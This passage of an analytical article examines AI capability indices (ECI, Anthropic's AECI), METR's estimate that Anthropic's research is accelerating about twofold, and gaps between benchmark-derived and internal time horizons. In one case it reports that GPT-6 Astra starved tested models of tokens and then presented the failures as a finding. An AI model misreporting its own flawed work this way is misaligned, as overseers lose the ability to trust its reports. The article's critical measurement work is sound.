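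The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated progress was steady, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there were a 25% chance that an acceleration was under way, and the method never missed a real one, an alarm would raise that probability to only 47%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

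On real data, the method put the breakpoint in spring 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points. This is a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of two. The simulations do not test Lewis's objection that the benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models, because the simulated benchmarks became harder at a steady rate.

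### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, called AECI. The company fits the index largely to unpublished internal benchmarks, which lets it rate unreleased models and add harder tests when public ones become too easy. Epoch AI cannot run those benchmarks, so the two indices share only some of their scores.

Still, AECI and ECI agree fairly well on older models. The AECI values below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The ECI values are converted from Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimates.

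| Model | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | 129.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (October 2024) | 133 | 133.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | 136.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 | 139.8 |
| o1 | 142.5 | 141.2 |
| o3 | 149 | 146.7 |

No model's AECI and ECI scores differ by more than 2.3 points, but the gaps between models agree less well than the scores do. The gap from GPT-4o to o3 is 22 points on the AECI and about 18 on the ECI, so the same progress looks almost a quarter larger on Anthropic's scale. The indices could differ more for recent models, for which they have fewer scores in common, and an unreleased model has no ECI score. An AECI value should not be read as an ECI value, even though both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

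The rate of progress on AECI matters because Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to how fast progress is. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration. Such a threshold requires an interval scale, because changing the zero or the unit preserves the ratio of two rates, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others can change it.

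METR staff reviewed internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If progress had actually been steady throughout, an AECI point gained since October 2025 would represent only about half as much improvement as one gained earlier.

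The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and it falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. In the table above, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are 10 points and eight months apart, or about 15 points a year, while GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points and eleven months apart, or about 24 points a year. Recent progress looks like less of an acceleration when compared with the faster rate, which suggests how including other developers' models could lower the estimate.

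METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. But it notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, and that benchmark gains may not carry over to real work.

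Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AECI trend is therefore the main evidence readers can examine, but it was not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

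The estimates are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. That is 0.03 below two, a negligible gap compared with METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who did not see the redacted evidence, reads METR's assessment as showing that the threshold has been crossed.

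### A steeper trend or a one-time jump

Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement, which makes it hard to tell whether progress jumped once or sped up. Anthropic's best models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it.

A one-time jump can look like faster growth if a researcher fits a single line through it. Suppose a company's models had been gaining 14 points a year and then gained 27 in one year. Growth appears to have accelerated 1.9-fold. But if 6 of those points came from a one-time jump, the underlying rate was 21 points a year, a 1.5-fold acceleration. Both accounts fit the year's total gain, but the first predicts a gain of 27 points the next year and the second predicts 21.

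According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the scores of public models alone could be explained by a single jump with no change of speed afterwards. Adding METR's scores for unreleased models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The trend could also combine a jump with faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one fits the points well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to start benefiting from the model, the ratio is 1.69.

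These figures depend heavily on which models the line includes. Opus models on their own have recently gained almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two rates cannot both continue for long, because Opus would overtake the larger Mythos models. The Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos outputs, which would make their high rate temporary.

dprkay still thinks that the current acceleration is about twofold, but that it was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. The chart has too few models and too much uncertainty to settle the matter. More models released after the jump would help, since a single steep line and a jump followed by a gentler one move further apart each month.

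### What an index can add to training loss

Training loss, an alternative to benchmark indices, measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and argued that loss has important drawbacks as a limit.

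The main limitation of loss as a measure of progress is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Kaplan uses AECI to show how much this matters. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower.

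oaoage reports that companies can also shift loss by changing the training set-up or the test format, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Anthropic proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

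Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 does not require an interval scale. Stretching AECI would change the 12-point gap, but o3, despite its higher loss, would still rank above GPT-4.5. A limit set at a fixed level of capability does not require an interval scale either, because stretching the scale moves the limit along with the models and leaves each model on the same side of it. A limit on the speed of progress, such as Anthropic's twofold threshold, does require one, because stretching the scale can change the measured speed.

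## How converted scores fare on autonomous work and AI research

METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a new model, so people who want a time horizon sooner estimate it from other benchmarks. These estimates provide a fair test of a conversion because forecasters commit to them before METR publishes its measurement. Conversions are harder to test on long tasks from real work. No one publishes a matching measurement for these tasks, so researchers have to compare converted horizons with what agents accomplish on the job.

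### Predicting horizons from benchmark scores

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI followed almost immediately with GPT-5.3-Codex. A forecaster estimated both models' time horizons in three steps:

1. Extend the ECI. Some recent models had results only on benchmarks outside the index, so the forecaster added four (SWE-Bench Pro, ARC-AGI-2, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval) and refitted the item response model. The fit used ten benchmarks, all of which test agents or difficult reasoning.
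2. Relate capability to METR's results. For eight models that METR had already tested, all released in 2025 after o3, the forecaster fitted the line log(horizon) = a + b × capability, once for 50% horizons and once for 80%. Stronger models had more weight, because new models should resemble them most.
3. Read the new models' horizons off the line.

The line closely matched METR's results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's models tended to fall slightly below the line and several of OpenAI's fell above it, as one would expect if each company's models have their own strengths.

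The two new models had only a few scores each and shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The regression still gave Opus a much longer time horizon than Codex, largely because Opus scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest benchmark in the fit. The forecaster suspected both companies of publishing their most flattering results, and settled on 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. The forecaster's Twitter followers had guessed an average of 7.9 hours for Opus and 8.7 for Codex.

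METR added both models to its results on 20 February. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with an upper limit of 98 hours, according to the newsletter Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI*. The March correction lowered the estimate to 12 hours, 38% above the forecast. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a horizon doubles with every 4.5 ECI points, so the forecast missed by the equivalent of two points. The 90% interval for a leading model's ECI can be more than six points wide, so even a perfect formula would often miss by two points. However, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to contain all the forecasts, so their agreement with METR is only weak evidence for the conversion.

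Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added them, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro rose. Opus's estimated capability depended heavily on its ARC-AGI-2 score, and Codex had a score on SWE-Bench Pro, so Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although nobody had retested either model. Gemini took the lead with a predicted horizon of 11 hours. The forecaster expected the true figure to be lower because METR's measurement of the previous Gemini was 18.5% below the line.

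When a model has few scores, a change in one benchmark's estimated difficulty can noticeably shift its estimated capability. Suppose a model's estimated capability depends on four equally weighted scores. If a new competitor's scores lower the estimated difficulty of one of those benchmarks by eight ECI points, the model's estimated capability falls by two points and its predicted horizon by 27%.

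Time horizons from other benchmarks can also grow at the same rate as METR's but be longer or shorter. Early in 2026, estimates from WeirdML doubled about every five months, much as METR's did, but were almost four times as long. A regression on METR's results corrects for this difference as long as the new models and tasks resemble those used to fit it, which may not be true of work inside an AI company.

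### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measures whether coding agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. An AI agent classifies the sessions, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably take, counting only those whose outcome it can establish. Between January and July, success rates generally rose in several of these groups. However, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

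OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, examines where the agents' performance is uneven. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. At METR's average slope, that gap corresponds to a sixteenfold difference in task length. If the inference tasks took people no longer than the checks, the type of work affected success as much as that difference in length would.

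In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared such internal figures, taken from OpenAI's data and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with horizons inferred from benchmarks. At 80% success, the horizons Naam derived from the same models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, Naam's conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These last ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

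Google DeepMind's own safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also describes limited autonomy in AI research. Agents are automating some components, but people remain involved, and the company finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development.

A horizon of 12 minutes sounds hard to square with OpenAI's September announcement that it had an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But an agent can sometimes do a task long before it does such tasks reliably. If OpenAI's 46% and Naam's 12 minutes describe the same model and the same kind of tasks, they are enough to draw a curve:

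1. Tasks of two to four hours have a typical length of √(2 × 4) = 2.8 hours, or 170 minutes. A success rate of 46% there means log-odds of −0.16.
2. At 12 minutes, a success rate of 80% means log-odds of 1.39.
3. The log-odds fall by 1.55 while the natural logarithm of the length rises by 2.65, so the slope is about 0.58.
4. The curve crosses 50% at about 130 minutes.

This curve predicts about a one-in-five success rate on tasks that take three eight-hour days. If a person chose the tasks and stepped in when necessary, an agent like this could seem like an intern who handles some multi-day jobs, but it could not take over such jobs unsupervised.

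The curve also shows how much the gap depends on the success rate. Ho and colleagues' formula converts GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 into a 50% horizon of 36 hours. The table compares that horizon with OpenAI's internal tasks, assuming the agents there were about as capable as Astra.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI | 36 hours | 6.6 hours (from Naam's ratio) |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | 2.2 hours | 12 minutes |
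| Ratio | 17 | 33 |

At a 50% success rate, the 33-fold ratio therefore shrinks by about half, to 17-fold. That is still more than four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the rate METR measured on TH1.1 for models released since 2023.

### Where a 33-fold gap could come from

Naam concludes that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do at work. That is one possible explanation, but the conversion from the ECI to hours could also be wrong, or the internal tasks could differ from METR's in ways that make the same ability look smaller.

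The conversion accounts for some of the largest ratios. The best public model on 1 September had an ECI of 162.5, which Ho and colleagues' formula converts to a 50% horizon of 21 hours. If the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as METR first found, it would be 3.5 to 5.2 hours. Naam's figure for that date, 26.7 hours, is five to eight times as long. A line fitted to newer models may be steeper than Ho and colleagues' line from 2025, but METR has no reliable measurements above 16 hours that would show which line is right. With Ho and colleagues' formula, the ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon falls from 133 to between 17 and 26.

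The smaller ratio of 33 is harder to explain away. This table shows how much five possible problems could reduce it. The first three are problems with the conversion, and the last two are problems with OpenAI's tasks.

| Possible problem | Reduces the gap by a factor of |
|---|---|
| The ECI is three points too high | 1.6 |
| The tasks in METR's suite are unusually easy for AI | about 2 |
| Beyond o3, horizons grow 20% more slowly with ECI than the formula assumes | 1.8 |
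| Nobody could complete 15% of the internal tasks | 4 |
| OpenAI's human times describe people who know the project | 5 to 18 |

Even if all three conversion problems occurred at once and skewed the scores in the same direction, the gap would still be nearly sixfold, so the conversion alone is unlikely to explain it.

Impossible tasks limit the success rate an agent can reach. METR reviews its tasks and removes broken ones, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that has no solution, or abandon the request halfway. If 15% of tasks are like this, an agent with an observed success rate of 80% completes 94% of the possible ones. Correcting both points on the curve lengthens the 80% horizon from 12 minutes to about 49, but the 50% horizon only from about 130 minutes to 200. The 15% figure is invented, but critics have raised this objection with Naam. They have also objected that the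 ECI may not be the best measure and that Anthropic may simply be far ahead.

The largest factor in the table, 5 to 18, comes from how human time is defined. It is based on METR's comparison of contractors, who are as new to a project as METR's testers, with maintainers who know the code. A task that takes an OpenAI employee 12 minutes might therefore take one of those testers between one hour and three and a half. OpenAI describes its figure only as the estimated time a human would take, so it is unclear whether that person knows the code. The factor also comes from a single organisation's code. Even so, multiplying the low end of the range, 5, by a factor of 4 for a modest share of impossible tasks gives 20, which would account for most of the gap.

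Other features of OpenAI's data make its agents look better than they would under METR's method. A success can include help from a researcher. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate and probably avoid those the agent has failed at before. OpenAI also leaves out sessions with uncertain outcomes, some of which may be unnoticed failures.

OpenAI found that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, Newsroom America reports, and experts disagree about what that means. If the difference comes mainly from how OpenAI and METR define human time, the agents' ability is the same and only the unit differs. If it comes from the vague goals and missing context of real work, agents lack an ability that METR's suite barely measures. OpenAI could separate the two effects by having newcomers do a sample of its internal tasks under METR's rules.

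Naam's argument about growth avoids part of this difficulty, because a constant error in human times does not affect how fast horizons grow. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is better evidence of a real difference than the 33-fold ratio. However, OpenAI reports that researchers had been handing over more high-level and longer tasks during the year, so the mix of tasks was changing. If tasks of a given length became as hard over those months as tasks twice as long had been, an agent whose horizon had doubled on a fixed set of tasks would seem to have made no progress. Impossible tasks also slow measured growth, because they limit the success rate no matter how much the agent improves on the other tasks.

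### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI avoided some of these problems by giving several models the same tasks from its own staff's work and marking the results as it would an employee's. In an earlier trial, its researcher Anson Ho had tried to hand over parts of the job to AI, but it failed every task. The larger version in October 2026 tested six models on 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Agents had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would.

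The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) still count this as failure, because Epoch AI could hand the task over only if a model met 100%, and a manager would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier criteria. For example, they proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

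In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic scorer that checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report might well have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but drew a chart too cluttered to read easily. In general, the models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

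In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models again, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard for employees.

This result conflicts sharply with a literal reading of the converted scores. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 converts to a 50% horizon of about 124 hours, or three working weeks. If each of 11 tasks took a person eight hours, a model with that horizon should complete about ten of them at a slope of 0.87, and nine at the flatter slope of OpenAI's internal curve. Drafting a short article or designing a graphic rarely takes longer than eight hours, so errors in the human times cannot explain a complete failure.

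But the selection of tasks makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the company now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them leaves only tasks that models fail, however much of the staff's work the models could take over. Eleven tasks is also a small sample. A model that could pass 20% of all such tasks would still fail all 11 in a random sample about 9% of the time.

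Requiring a result to meet every criterion hides progress until late. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each of them independently. At 65% per criterion, it meets all ten about once in 75 tries. At 80%, it does so about once in nine tries, and at 93%, about half the time. Going from 65% to 80% would be a large improvement in quality, yet a trial of 11 tasks might still produce one acceptable result or none. Real criteria are not independent, since one misunderstanding can spoil several at once, but the pattern is similar.

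Putting such a trial on a common scale therefore requires choosing between two scores, the average and the pass rate. An average of 65% converts to a capability just above the tasks' difficulty. A pass rate of zero can't be converted, because the formula would need the logarithm of zero. It shows only that the capability is probably well below the difficulty. The average suits someone who wants a useful draft, while the pass rate is relevant to whether an agent can work without a supervisor.

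### METR's tests of judgment

METR has also begun testing work that no program can score. Kinniment and colleagues introduced the TH2 suite in METR's November update, which includes two kinds of judgment task related to automating AI research.

In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Designing evaluations is a large part of METR's work, so its staff can judge whether they would use the results. A design can run without errors and still be worthless if it measures the wrong thing or if an agent can pass it by a trick. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above the bar, compared with clearly below it a year earlier. Both can be true only if the bar is lower than what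 METR's staff would call useful, or if a borderline design does not count as useful.

The ratings show improvement but not how fast it happened, because the labels have an order but no unit. METR could ask raters to compare pairs of designs, some by people and some by models, and fit a capability scale to their choices, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. That would put human and AI designers on one scale, though only for this kind of work.

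In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are hard to put on a common scale because the task has no answer key. When a model and a human rater disagree, either may be wrong, or the question may have no settled answer. Disagreement between raters also limits how well any model can do. If two equally good raters' scores correlate at 0.5, a model that perfectly predicted the average score of all such raters would correlate at only √0.5, or 0.71, with any one of them. A fair comparison has to test the model and a human against the same reference, such as the average score of the remaining raters.

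METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

### Passing the tests and satisfying a reviewer

The same coding solution can be scored by automatic tests and by a human reviewer, so the two methods can be compared directly. METR made this comparison in a follow-up to its original time-horizon study and found that agents perform substantially worse under holistic scoring, which judges the work as a whole. Automatic tests usually check whether code does what it should. A reviewer also considers whether other people can understand and maintain the code, and whether it fits the rest of the project.

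Even a moderate drop has a large effect on horizons. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.87, and reviewers accept three quarters of the solutions that pass the tests, whatever the task's length. Two thirds of attempts must then pass the tests for half to be acceptable. This happens at a task length of 54 minutes, so the 50% horizon shrinks by more than half. The agent no longer has an 80% horizon, because even on the shortest tasks no more than 75% of attempts would satisfy a reviewer.

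Agents' results depend on the type of task as well as the scoring. METR's original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, those with more of the complications of ordinary work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, and much of that gap may have closed. OpenAI's employee tasks and Epoch AI's trial are newer evidence that agents still do worse when tasks are messier and people judge the results.

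### The five assumptions on long, open-ended tasks

Every conversion between suites assumes comparable test conditions. For long tasks, the hardest condition to keep equal is human help. METR's agents work alone within fixed limits, while OpenAI's researchers can intervene. Counting interventions doesn't distinguish a one-line correction from an hour of debugging. To place assisted work on a common scale, researchers would have to record how much time people spent helping, or run the same tasks with and without help. That time also matters to employers, because an agent that completes an eight-hour task with ten minutes of supervision saves most of a workday.

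The task suites also have few models in common. OpenAI's internal tasks are linked to public benchmarks through OpenAI's models, and Google's through Gemini models. If OpenAI's training makes its models unusually good at the work its own researchers do, the link will make those tasks look easier than they are for other companies' models. Epoch AI's trial provides a better link because it includes models from more than one company, but only if researchers use the partial scores, since no model passed.

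Epoch AI calculates separate capability indices for mathematics and software, and the software index can rank models differently from the overall index. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 in software. If a point represents the same gain on each index, Astra's horizon is 1.4 times as long as Fable's by the overall scores, but Fable's is 1.6 times as long as Astra's by the software scores. The software index is the better choice for coding agents. No comparable index exists for research judgment, and OpenAI's agents provide little evidence about it because high-level planning makes up a minimal share of their output. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up as its capability measures did.

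The shape of the curve matters more as tasks get longer, because researchers have the least data on long tasks. The standard formula assumes that success approaches 100% on short tasks. When fitted to OpenAI's two points, it predicts success on 15% of tasks that take a 40-hour week. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, the same two points imply a steeper curve and a 7% success rate for those week-long tasks. Allowing for this ceiling makes the agent look more reliable on short tasks and weaker on long ones. Data from tasks that take a few minutes, where length should hardly matter, would show where the ceiling is.

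Human time is a poor measure of open-ended work because such work has no natural end. A person can design an evaluation in an afternoon or spend a month improving it, depending on the quality required. RE-Bench solved this by comparing agents' results with what people achieved in about eight hours, which works when a program can measure quality. For a research plan or an essay, raters would have to compare the agent's work with what people produced in two, eight and 40 hours, and find the length of time at which they prefer neither. Even then, tasks that take people longer might not be harder for models. Models still do worse than people at scoring arguments, but they can already rebuild some large programs, which takes a person far longer.
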